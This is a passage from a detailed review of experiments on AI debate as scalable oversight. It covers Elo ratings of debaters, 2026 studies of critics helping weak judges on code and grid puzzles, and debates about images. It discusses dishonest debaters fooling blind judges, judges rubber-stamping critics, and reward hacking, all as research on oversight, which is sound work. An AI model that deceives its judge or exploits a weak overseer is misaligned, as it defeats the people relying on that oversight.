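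From the results they calculated Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/500)).

Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points gives 61%, and a lead of 500 gives 91%. The researchers chose the ratings that best fitted the observed wins. They then repeated the calculation with each debater treated as two players, one for matches in which it had the right answer and one for matches in which it had the wrong one.

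On extractive tasks, stronger models had higher ratings and judges were more accurate when stronger models debated, as expected. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy hardly varied with them, probably because judges depend on the debaters only when they can't see the article, as on extractive tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also as strong as the best debaters, so as a judge it needed unusually little help from them. Results were broadly similar with Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge.

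Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, particularly on closed tasks. This is encouraging because debate depends on the truth being easier to defend. In the QuALITY experiments, that advantage had grown as debaters became more persuasive, which is the effect one would want from training. In the nine-task comparison, it grew slightly on extractive tasks and showed no clear trend on closed ones.

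These ratings are rough. Five debaters make ten pairs, so there were only about 50 matches per pair, spread over very different subjects. Both Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers suspect a bias towards models from the judge's own family. The evidence for mathematics, code and logic is much weaker than the study's summary suggests, which is that stronger debaters lead to more accurate judges across a range of tasks. Since the debaters wrote no rebuttals, these matches also don't show whether stronger models are better at exposing an opponent's mistakes, which is where their strength should matter most.

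### A "weakly promising" result

Kenton and colleagues call their findings "weakly promising signs for debate". They had wanted debate to clearly beat direct answering and ideally, on extractive tasks, to match a judge who had the article, but they report seeing neither. They think debate is likely a better form of supervision than consultancy, though they grant that consultancy is a weak baseline.

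"Weakly promising" seems right for debate compared with consultancy, but it is a generous answer to whether debate helps a judge with a closed task at all. One of the four judges improved significantly, two did worse, and neither better drafts nor more rounds made a measurable difference. The tasks are too short for the results to be strong evidence against the theory, but the results are a reason not to expect much from debate on exam-style questions.

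Unlike some of the study's other caveats, one suggests that its results may overstate how well debate works. The debaters were all models that had been trained with RLHF, partly for honesty, and such models may argue half-heartedly for an answer they think is wrong. Khan and colleagues had warned that debaters who concede inflate the judge's accuracy. If the debaters in this study were similarly reluctant, debate had an advantage it wouldn't have with a debater willing to lie, yet it still did no better than direct answering for most judges. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the tests with models trained only to be helpful.

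Training could favour debate, since the theory assumes trained debaters and the ones in this experiment were only prompted. The experiment also had no human judges, who had done better than model judges on QuALITY.

The judges may have been at a disadvantage too. Developers tune models to answer questions and measure their progress on question benchmarks, so models have far more practice at answering directly than at weighing two opposed speeches. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a little training on judging debates would be enough to beat direct answering. A result from reading comprehension gives this some support. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from debates between people. When the examples contained only the right answer, it became about as accurate a judge as the untrained Claude 2.1, but adding the human judges' written reasoning made it less accurate. Nobody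 tried either kind of training on the closed tasks.

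## Code and grid puzzles when the models write their own answers

In the nine-task comparison, the judge chose between two ready-made answers and knew that one was right. In two 2026 studies by the same team, the models wrote their own programs and solved the grid puzzles themselves, so the judge might see only wrong answers. In February, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate usually left the judge less accurate than consultancy did. In May, however, Elasky and colleagues reported large gains from debate with three pairings of models and none with two others.

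### Two wrong programs and a judge who accepts them

The February study paired GPT-5-mini as debater with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B. The tasks were Python problems from BigCodeBench+ and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI. Elasky and Nakasako tested two-proposer debate, where the judge rules separately on two written answers, and proposer-critic debate. Each format had a matching consultancy without the exchange, and a version in which the judge saw only the answers.

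The 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy covered two sets of tasks, two model families, two formats and two ways of picking speeches. Debate lost 11, tied four and won one. Judges who saw only the answers did as well or better in nearly every condition, and on the programming tasks they did significantly better than judges of either kind of debate (p < 0.001). Judges improved on solving the problems alone because they saw a stronger model's answer, and the speeches added no measurable benefit.

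Debate did the most damage when both answers were wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that two programs are meant to return the median of a list. One doesn't sort the list. The other sorts it but returns the larger of the two middle values when the list has an even length. Each debater traces an example on which its own program works and replies to the other's objections. The judge should reject both programs, but may conclude that at least one is right because the debaters argue so confidently over which one it is.

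When both GPT-5-mini programs were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time under consultancy and 11% under debate. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 30% when it saw only the answers, 39% with two consultants and 90% with two debaters. Elasky and Nakasako also found that two-consultant speeches changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge would have given on the answers alone. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. Even if all the other changes were improvements, debate caused a net loss of about 11 percentage points.

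Overall accuracy partly obscures this failure. At most 18% of rounds had two wrong programs, so a 51-point drop on those rounds lowers overall accuracy by at most nine points. But a supervisor needs the judge most in those rounds.

Elasky and Nakasako think judges are too credulous, and preliminary data suggested that judges tend to call both answers correct. The debate format may also contribute. The team later dropped two-proposer debate because, as *When does debate help a weak judge* explains, debaters have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge scores each only on its own answer. Faulty tests in the benchmark may account for some of the false positives on code, but they can't explain the whole pattern, because only eight of the 16 comparisons used code. At least three of debate's 11 losses therefore came on ARC-AGI, where an answer is right only if every square matches.

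### Picking the best of four speeches

Debate beat consultancy only once, in proposer-critic debate on ARC-AGI, when GPT-5-mini wrote four versions of each speech and submitted the one with the highest score. With one version per speech, the judge was right 72.6% of the time in debate and 78.0% in consultancy. Choosing from four versions raised the judge's accuracy to 80.1% in debate and lowered it to 75.0% in consultancy. Debate therefore gained 10.5 points relative to consultancy, 3 of them because consultancy got worse. The judge's false positive rate in debate fell by 14.7 points.

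The Qwen models showed a similar relative gain of 8.8 points on the puzzles. On code, selection favoured consultancy by about two points in the same format, and it made no significant difference to two-proposer debate on either task. Elasky and Nakasako suspect that debate speeches vary more in quality than consultancy speeches, so selection can improve debate more, at least when the task is hard enough for real disagreement. They take this as a hint that training debaters might help, but the evidence is limited because selection here leaves the answers unchanged, while training would change them too.

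On hard questions, which the models mostly failed, proposer-critic debate led consultancy by 18.4 points in answer accuracy, but the judge's verdicts were still more accurate under consultancy.

### A critic that is free to agree

The May study used only proposer-critic debate. The critic reads the proposer's answer and commits to agreeing or disagreeing. Both then give two rounds of speeches without changing position. Their instructions describe a collaborative review in which both can win if the answer is right and the critic agrees, so the critic gains nothing by attacking a correct answer. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the speeches.

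The code tasks were 976 competition problems from CodeContests+, and the puzzles were the 120 in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. The table gives macro-F1, which is high only if the judge both accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The critic's column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how well the critic's agreement or disagreement with the answers matched the truth. For the "one critique" column, the judge saw the critic's initial stance but no later speeches.

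| Debater and judge | Critic | Judge, answer only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, one critique | Judge, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 0.898 | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 0.741 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 0.856 | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 0.731 | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
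| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 0.735 | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three rows. It also beat showing the judge the answer alone, by 15 to 19 points, which it had not done in February. The sizes of these gains are uncertain, particularly for puzzles, where the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 23 points for the Gemini pair and from 6 to 26 for the Opus pair. Debate made no significant difference in the last two rows, where the samples were large enough to detect a gain of three to five points. The study may therefore have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

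Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. The paper reports that false positives fell by 7 to 10 points as a share of all answers. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from roughly 49% to 22% for the Gemini pair, from 70% to 47% for Opus and from 61% to 33% for Qwen3.5-122B, but stayed at about 42% for gpt-oss.

On the puzzles, the consultant's explanations made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. When shown only the answer, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly rejected a correct grid on 10.8% of puzzles and wrongly accepted an incorrect one on 13.3%. When the consultant also explained its rule, wrong rejections fell to 0.8%, but wrong acceptances rose to 18.3%. Adding a critic reduced wrong acceptances to 8.3% and wrong rejections to zero.

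The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain on code. Adding a second consultant made no significant difference to the Qwen3.5-122B pair, and the smaller Qwen judge did worse with one.

### When the critic knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and the judge to check the critic's claims.

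The table fits the view that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic scored 12 to 20 points above the judge alone, while in the other two it had no real advantage. The results don't fit the more familiar explanation that a critic helps whenever checking is easier for models than solving. Checking was easier for the debater in all five pairings, including the two where debate made no difference.

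Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairings above the other two one time in ten. The team considered at least three measures: the judge's general ability, the debater's advantage at checking over solving, and the critic's advantage over the judge. If all three were irrelevant and independent, at least one would rank the pairings this way about 27% of the time. The critic's advantage also has a built-in link to the result, because a judge that does badly alone increases that advantage and leaves debate more room for improvement.

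The best evidence for the explanation comes from a follow-up within one pairing. The researchers kept the programs and speeches of Qwen3.5-122B and changed only the judge, trying a larger model (the same size as the debaters) and a simpler prompt. The original prompt had told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to trace an example before deciding, and to reject a program only on the basis of a specific failing input.

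| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 | +7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 | +3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 | +1.9 points (not significant) |

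The scores with a critic stay close to the critic's own 0.856, whichever judge or prompt the researchers used. The scores without a critic rise as the judge improves, so debate's lead shrinks. One would expect this if the critic's ability determines how well the judge does.

The prompt result also halves the 14-point gain for this pairing, because about seven of those points came from instructions that made the judge worse at consultancy. Elasky and colleagues had noticed the judge inventing bugs in programs that both debaters had rightly called correct. In one case it claimed that a negative index would overwrite the last item of a list, although the preceding line of code ruled that out. They treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate of the gain. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with a simpler prompt, so the puzzle gains may be inflated too. However, a simpler prompt lowered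 the gpt-oss judge's score in every format, partly because the judge then gave more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

### Does the judge check what the critic says?

The team had Claude Opus review sampled transcripts using a questionnaire to see whether judges checked the critic's claims. A judge counted as verifying if it did its own work, such as tracing the program on an input or deriving the puzzle's rule from the examples, but not if it only summarised the debaters. The figures below are shares of the judge's correct verdicts.

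| Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate checked much less once a critic had spoken. In full debate, the Qwen3.5-35B judge checked in 98% of its correct verdicts and the gpt-oss judge in 31%. No human verified the reviewer's ratings, and one of the judges with near-perfect marks, Opus 4.5, is from the same model family as the reviewer. But the drop within the gpt-oss row, from 82% to 16%, is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is about 10 to 13 points either way.

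It is less clear that the lack of checking caused debate to fail. In both unsuccessful pairings the critic also had no useful advantage, so even a careful judge had little to gain. The study has no pairing of a strong critic with a judge that doesn't check, which would be needed to separate the two explanations. The gpt-oss judge may also have had little to check. In the one gpt-oss transcript that the paper prints in full, the critic's initial stance is the single word "DISAGREE", while the printed Qwen and Opus critics each gave a long analysis. If this is typical of gpt-oss, the 16% figure comes from a judge responding to an opinion given without reasons.

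A high verification rate doesn't prove that the checking decided the verdict, either. A judge can trace a program at length and still just reach the critic's verdict. The June version of *When does debate help a weak judge* concedes that the judge's behaviour is "likely just rubber stamping". With the Qwen3.5-35B judge, recall (the share of answers of a given kind that the judge labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop would happen even if the judge never copied the critic, because critics make their mistakes on harder problems, where the judge would struggle anyway. Still, the drop is steep, and it is consistent with judges' scores being so close to the critic's.

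Copying the critic's verdict does no harm if the critic is honest and better than the judge, but then the developer could skip the judge. A judge is useful because critics may be mistaken or dishonest, and these critics had no incentive to mislead. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the set-up was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The team agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they also wanted to test competitive debate.

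### A grid with one copy too many

The clearest success among the published transcripts is an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in which Opus 4.6 argues and Opus 4.5 judges. Each of the puzzle's five examples turns a small grid into a 20-by-20 grid that contains the small grid and continues its winding pattern. The proposer's answer puts one copy of the 10-by-10 test grid in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, and gets 165 of the 400 squares wrong.

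Under consultancy, the consultant described the answer as four quadrants, with the original in two corners and flipped copies in the other two. The judge confirmed that the rows matched this description and accepted the answer without testing the description against the examples, which it does not fit.

In the debate, the critic pointed out the second copy and said that the third example, also 10 by 10, has no such copy. It then dropped the objection because the small grid does appear at the bottom right in the fifth example, and it agreed with the proposer. The judge returned to the objection, compared all five examples, and concluded that the small grid appears exactly once in each. It rejected the answer with 70% confidence. The critic's objection helped by giving the judge a specific point to check, even though the critic's own verdict was wrong.

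The judge found a similar error in a programming problem, according to the full transcript, though Elasky and colleagues credit the critic. The task is to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The program rejects any s below n, but it should reject any s below 2n − 1, the smallest possible total. The critic declared the program free of bugs. The judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the program printed a tree with a total of 5, and ruled against both the program and the critic.

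The critic had worked out the 2n − 1 bound in its reasoning, but only after committing to agree. Its instructions were not to change position, so it kept defending the program. In its next speech, the proposer dismissed concerns about this kind of input, which suggests that the other participants could read the critic's reasoning. If the judge could read it too, the critic may have helped by accident.

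### A formula that fits three examples

The printed failure involves gpt-oss and a problem about an infinite grid. The task is to find how many points one must block so that no path of single steps leads from the points within distance n of the origin to any point farther away. The problem gives the answers 4, 8 and 16 for n = 1, 2 and 3. The proposer's program rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies by four, with a special case for n = 0. This fits all three examples.

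The program fails at n = 4, where it prints 16 instead of 20. Twenty of the points within distance 4 have a neighbour outside that distance. Each can be paired with a different outside neighbour, and at least one point in every pair must be blocked.

The critic correctly disagreed with the program but never mentioned n = 4. It attacked a different program that prints 4n, and claimed that the output for n = 3 would be 12. In its last speech, it endorsed the proposer's formula and claimed that the program prints 0 for n = 0. The judge compared these claims with the code, found them false, and accepted the program with 99% confidence without checking the formula itself.

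The transcript shows that the code does have a special case for n = 0, so the judge was right to dismiss the objection. The paper says that the code has no such case and presents this as a judge ignoring a correct objection, as does the first version of *When does debate help a weak judge*. The example therefore illustrates an unhelpful critic more than a judge that fails to check. It also shows that a correct "disagree" can be useless to a judge who asks for reasons.

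Critics wrongly objected to a correct answer on 3% to 11% of programming problems, compared with 1% to 2% of puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that an invented puzzle rule is easy to refute with the worked examples, while a faulty trace of a program looks plausible to a judge that can't run it. One critic left out the line that updates a counter, reported a wrong output, and repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the missing line.

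### One critique instead of a full debate

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic's initial stance produced nearly all of the gain. Judges who saw only the answer and that stance gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems, and their macro-F1 scores didn't differ significantly. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but didn't make the judge more accurate.

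One critique is also cheaper than a full debate. With stored answers, a critique cost about $0.021 per programming problem for the Qwen3.5-122B pair, compared with $0.059 for a debate. For Opus on the puzzles, a critique cost $0.76 and a debate cost $1.55.

The nine-task study had also found no significant benefit from extra rounds. The tasks in both studies were short, and a critic that can find the faulty step in a competition program can name it immediately. The result is weak evidence about longer work, such as changes across a large codebase, and it doesn't rule out a use for rebuttals in training.

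### Why the two studies disagree

Several things changed between February and May, and no experiment varied them one at a time.

| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters and judges | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano; Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B | Five pairings, mostly larger or newer models |
| Format | Two proposers, or proposer and critic | Proposer and critic |
| Tasks | BigCodeBench+ and ARC-AGI | CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2 |
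| Main score | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |

The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it rewards judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. In reply, the team published plain accuracies. Debate still beat consultancy by 7.6 points for the Qwen3.5-122B pair and by about 11 points for each of the two puzzle pairings, so the change of score doesn't explain its advantage.

Dropping two-proposer debate removed the format with the worst failure, but that can't explain everything either. In February, debate did significantly worse in six of the eight two-proposer comparisons. By subtraction, it apparently also lost five of the eight proposer-critic comparisons.

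The models are a more promising explanation. Qwen3-4B judged in both studies, with different debaters and tasks, and debate did not beat consultancy either time. The judges that gained from debate in May were all larger or newer. This fits the team's view that debate helps only when the judge has a certain level of ability. But the tasks and the size of the gap between debater and judge changed along with the models. Running May's models on February's tasks would help separate these effects.

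In May's results, the type of task is also confounded with the models. Debate helped in both puzzle pairings and in one of three code pairings, but no pairing was tested on both puzzles and code.

### Testing a critic before relying on it

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking for the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before using debate to score answers. Suppose a developer has 200 answers from the proposer, of which 140 are right and 60 are wrong. The judge and the critic each see the problem and the answer, with no speeches, and say whether the answer is right. (The numbers are invented.)

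| | Judge alone | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 140 | 126 | 133 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 60 | 36 | 18 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The critic leads the judge by 18 points, about as much as in the successful pairings, so a critique is worth trying. If the critic had accepted 33 of the wrong answers instead of 18, it would have caught only three more than the judge, a difference that could easily be luck. The developer would then need a larger sample or a better critic.

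The next step is to show the judge the critiques and look at the cases where the critic was wrong. Here the critic made 25 mistakes, rejecting seven right answers and accepting 18 wrong ones. Suppose the judge alone had been right on ten of these. If it is still right on nine after reading the critiques, it is probably weighing them against its own work, but if it is right on only one, it is copying them. A judge that copies may score just as well overall, but it won't catch the critic's mistakes.

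With a labelled sample, the developer can also skip the prediction and measure the benefit directly, by comparing the judge's verdicts with and without the critique. At the Qwen prices above, 200 critiques with their verdicts would cost about $4, and at the Opus prices about $150. Labels are harder to get, because developers want debate most for work that nobody can mark reliably. They would have to test the critic on easier problems and hope that its advantage carries over.

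## Questions about images

Researchers use "multimodal" for two different kinds of experiment. In one, the judge sees the same image as the AIs, whose only advantage is that they understand it better, so this is a capability gap. In the other, only the AIs see the image, and a blind judge reads what they write about it. This brings back the information asymmetry of the reading-comprehension experiments, but without the tool that verified quotations. A claim about an image, such as "the line rises after March", is harder to check than whether a sentence occurs in a story, which a program can do.

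### A chart whose axis starts at 90

In a hypothetical bar chart of a company's sales in two years, the first bar reaches 100 and the second 110, but the vertical axis starts at 90, so the second bar is twice as tall. The question is whether sales grew by 10% or doubled.

Suppose a consultant argues that they doubled, and correctly points out that the second bar is twice as tall as the first. A blind judge who suspects a trick may ask where the axis starts. The consultant, lying or misreading, answers that it starts at zero and that the bars reach 10 and 20. The judge can't fault this answer, because it fits everything else the consultant has said and describes a possible chart.

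In a debate, the opponent says that the axis starts at 90. The blind judge now knows which fact decides the question but still can't check it, and must choose between two coherent descriptions. A judge who can see the chart might, with only the consultant, look at the bars and agree that one is twice as tall. In a debate, the opponent tells this judge to look at the bottom of the axis, and reading one number settles the dispute. Debate should therefore help most when the judge can check a detail but wouldn't have thought to.

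Models can produce convincing descriptions of things that aren't there. *DREAM* (2026), which studies debates among models that can read images, gives an example in which one model, asked about a building, described a garden with pink cosmos flowers and a bumblebee. A judge who couldn't see the image might wonder what a garden had to do with the question, but would find nothing wrong with the description itself.

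### Six pixels that can't lie

The earliest debate experiment, in *AI safety via debate*, had a way to settle such disputes. The judge was a small image classifier that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two players saw the whole digit. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a total of four or six pixels to the judge. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The players could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any.

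| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar must keep to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted an image as an honest win only if the honest player won all nine games, so giving the judge only two digits to choose from doesn't inflate the last column. Much of the gain comes from making the liar commit to one claim, since a liar who can switch claims can adapt to whatever the honest player reveals. The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only the pixels that form the digit, so an honest player couldn't show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

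Irving and colleagues compared debate with random pixels. They had no condition in which a single player chose all the pixels, so they didn't test consultancy. The players used a search program instead of trained models. The program could try out moves on the judge itself, which gave the players a much stronger position than a real debater would have.

The team also played an informal version with people, in which the debaters argued in ordinary language about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each could reveal only one pixel during the debate. In their example, the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and the liar replies that it's a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that if it were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green. The two eventually disagree about the colour of one pixel, and the honest debater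 reveals it. Although the judge saw almost none of the photograph, the team found it extremely difficult to lie, because either player could expose a false claim about a colour.

Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the revealed material can't be a lie, a condition both games rely on. They compare debate without this condition to debating whether a coin landed heads when nobody shows the coin. For the bar chart, letting each debater show the judge one small piece of the image would be enough.

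### A blind judge with only descriptions

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) gave the judge no such piece. Their four experts were vision-language models, which take both images and text, and each had about 7 billion parameters. The judge was a text-only reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, so it was weaker than the experts only in that it could not take images as input.

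The questions came from MME (yes-or-no questions about pictures), MathVista (mathematics with diagrams and charts) and MMMU (college-level questions). Two models debated a question only when they had answered it differently, and each defended its own answer for two rounds. The judge read the question, the transcript and each model's description of the image. Consultancy used the same questions and was open, meaning that a single model defended its own answer. The judge asked that model questions and saw only its description of the image.

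The table gives accuracy on the questions where the named model disagreed with another.

| Expert | Expert alone | Judge with consultancy | Judge with debate | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 12.8 points |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 7.0 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 0.6 points |

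Debate beat consultancy in every row, but it added almost nothing for Qwen2.5-VL, the best expert and so the one a developer would normally consult. The most likely reason is that a debate always brings in a second model. When Molmo-O, the weakest expert, is the consultant, the judge hears only that model, but in a debate the judge also hears a better one. Both procedures could lower accuracy when the two models were very unequal, as Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL were on MME. The study didn't include double consultancy, so it can't show whether the exchange between the models helped or whether two descriptions were better than one.

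It also has no score for the judge working from the question alone, and some of the questions hardly need the image. One of the printed MMMU examples asks how many molecules of saccharin can be made from 30 carbon atoms, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen. A judge who knows that saccharin is C₇H₅NO₃S can work out the answer, four, without the image. Part of the improvement over the experts may therefore come from the judge's own knowledge.

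Adhikari and Lapata also compared how often each expert convinced the judge and how often it was right. In debate, the two rates were roughly equal. In consultancy, every expert except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right. This fits the finding that judges are too ready to believe an open consultant, but the comparison itself favours debate, because two consultants who disagree can both convince the judge in their separate sessions, while at most one of two debaters can win.

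### What a blind judge can check

Without the image, the judge can only look for weaknesses in the text. Adhikari and Lapata told it to rate each claim for relevance, plausibility and credibility, keep the claims with top marks, and check them against the same model's description. In one printed verdict, the judge marked down a debater for counting cars in the picture when its description had mentioned only clouds and sky. This check catches careless errors, but a model that describes a false scene consistently will pass. The credibility instructions also reward detail, which a model can easily invent.

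The method can also fail when both debaters contradict themselves. One printed debate is about whether New Jersey has more hospital beds per million people than Georgia, on a map where darker states have more. In the first round, one debater says that Georgia is darker and the other says that New Jersey is. In the second round, each reverses its account of the shading but keeps its original answer. A judge who marks both down for inconsistency has no basis for a decision, although anyone who could see the map could compare the two shades.

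Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can mislead the judge, and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image. None of their debaters was trying to deceive, since each model defended its own answer. A debater assigned to lie would be a harder test for a judge that can't see the image.

They also used the verdicts for training. The judge model turned each verdict into an explanation written as if its author could see the image, and two vision-language models learned to imitate these explanations. Each model was then tested on a collection left out of its training. Average accuracy for LLaVA-1.5, which had taken no part in the debates, rose from 45.3% to 52.1% with explanations from debates and fell to 43.4% with those from consultancies. For LLaVA-OneVision, it rose from 63.2% to 67.5% with debate and to 65.0% with consultancy.

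The gains are surprising because the judge was wrong in about four debates out of ten, and the researchers didn't filter out the wrong verdicts. Some of the improvement may come from imitating a larger model's way of reasoning. That can't explain the whole difference between debate and consultancy, because the same model wrote both sets of explanations and consultancy produced twice as many. Because the gains came from imitating written explanations, they don't show what happens when models are rewarded for convincing a blind judge.

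### When the judge is the same model

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* uses the sighted design, in which the judge can see the image, for MMMU questions with two answer choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model in the study that could read images, so it served as debater, consultant and judge. With no weaker judge, the task tests whether a model answers better after reading arguments by copies of itself.

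Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer on 71% of the image questions, so its accuracy as an unaided judge should be about 71%. That left room for improvement, but debate didn't differ significantly from direct answering (p = 0.11).

The paper's main text and appendix disagree about whether assigned consultancy was significantly worse than debate on images. Consultancy may have been significantly worse than direct answering but not significantly worse than debate, in which case the main text is worded too broadly. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the study shouldn't count as evidence that debate beats consultancy on images.

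Kenton and colleagues drew their sample from 2,035 MMMU questions that come with an expert's explanation. They chose these so that a later version could show the explanation to the debaters but not the judge, as in their pair of GPQA tasks. A comparison with a weaker judge that can see the image would be more useful for studying capability gaps.

### Does a sighted judge look?

A model that is given an image may not use it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had models choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, then repeated the test without the image. GPT-4o's agreement with human judges fell only from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another. The other five models also lost little, and two did slightly better without the image on the first benchmark.

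The judges tended to choose the more informative answer. In one example, the question is about the name of a park. The correct answer is that the image doesn't show the name, and the other answer is a name supposedly written on a bench. The judge picks the second, although the same model answers correctly when asked directly. On the first benchmark, GPT-4o was 59 points less accurate when the more informative answer was wrong. Making the answers equally long reduced this gap to about 45 points, so length was only part of the problem.

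This bias should matter more in assigned consultancy than in debate. An assigned consultant adds detail to only one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. In a debate, both answers get detailed support, and the opponent can say that the bench has no writing on it. Nobody seems to have tested whether debate reduces the bias in this way.

The small effect of removing the image doesn't prove that judges ignore it. On the first benchmark, people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of cases, so a judge can score well there from the text alone. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tested this more directly. They changed one visual claim in a sound piece of reasoning about an image to make it false but still fluent, then checked whether the judge scored the original higher. A judge that couldn't see the image would do so at most half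 the time. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time on average, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, did so 87% of the time. These averages are rough because they give equal weight to four sets of questions, two of which had only 16 and 22 items.

They also show that a common check can understate how well a judge reads images. The check involves editing the image so that a false claim becomes true and seeing whether the verdict changes. A judge may miss the edit even though it reads the original image well. On one of the small sets, Llama 3.2 Vision preferred the true version every time but scored zero on the edited images. Judges also depend heavily on images when there is no answer text. In *VisionQ* (2026), where models compare the outputs of computer-vision methods, replacing the images with blanks brought six judges close to chance.

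When shown the image, a current model is therefore probably a better judge than Gemini 1.5 Pro was in 2024, but it could still miss a false claim about an axis in a fluent argument. In a debate, an opponent could at least point out the error.

### Two studies and no video

Only the study with one model in every role and the study with a blind judge appear to compare debate with consultancy on images. No study seems to do so for video, where a judge might have to find the relevant few seconds before checking anything. The visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 don't test whether a judge can see, because their grids of colours can be written out exactly as text.

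Other work on debate about images has different aims. *iMAD* (2025) shows the image to the judge and tells the debaters to justify their answers from it, to make the final answer more accurate. *MAD-Sherlock* (2024) uses debate to detect images paired with misleading text, and in one version the judge reads only the transcript. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) does include consultancy, but its judges choose between two written statements.

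A better experiment would use the same images and arguments with three judges: one that can't see the image, one that can ask to see a small part of it, and one that sees all of it but reads images less well than the debaters. If debate's lead over consultancy appeared only when the judge could see the disputed detail, the problem would be the missing evidence. If the lead was small even when the judge saw the whole image, showing judges more of the image wouldn't be enough.

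## Mathematics, from judging answers to training on the verdicts

The nine-task comparison tested mathematics only with short programs for school word problems (GSM8KQA). In 2026, two teams moved on to competition problems that the models had to solve themselves. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge mark the solutions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used the judge's verdicts as rewards for training, which is what debate was originally meant for. (Zachary Kenton also led the nine-task comparison.)

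### A critic on competition problems

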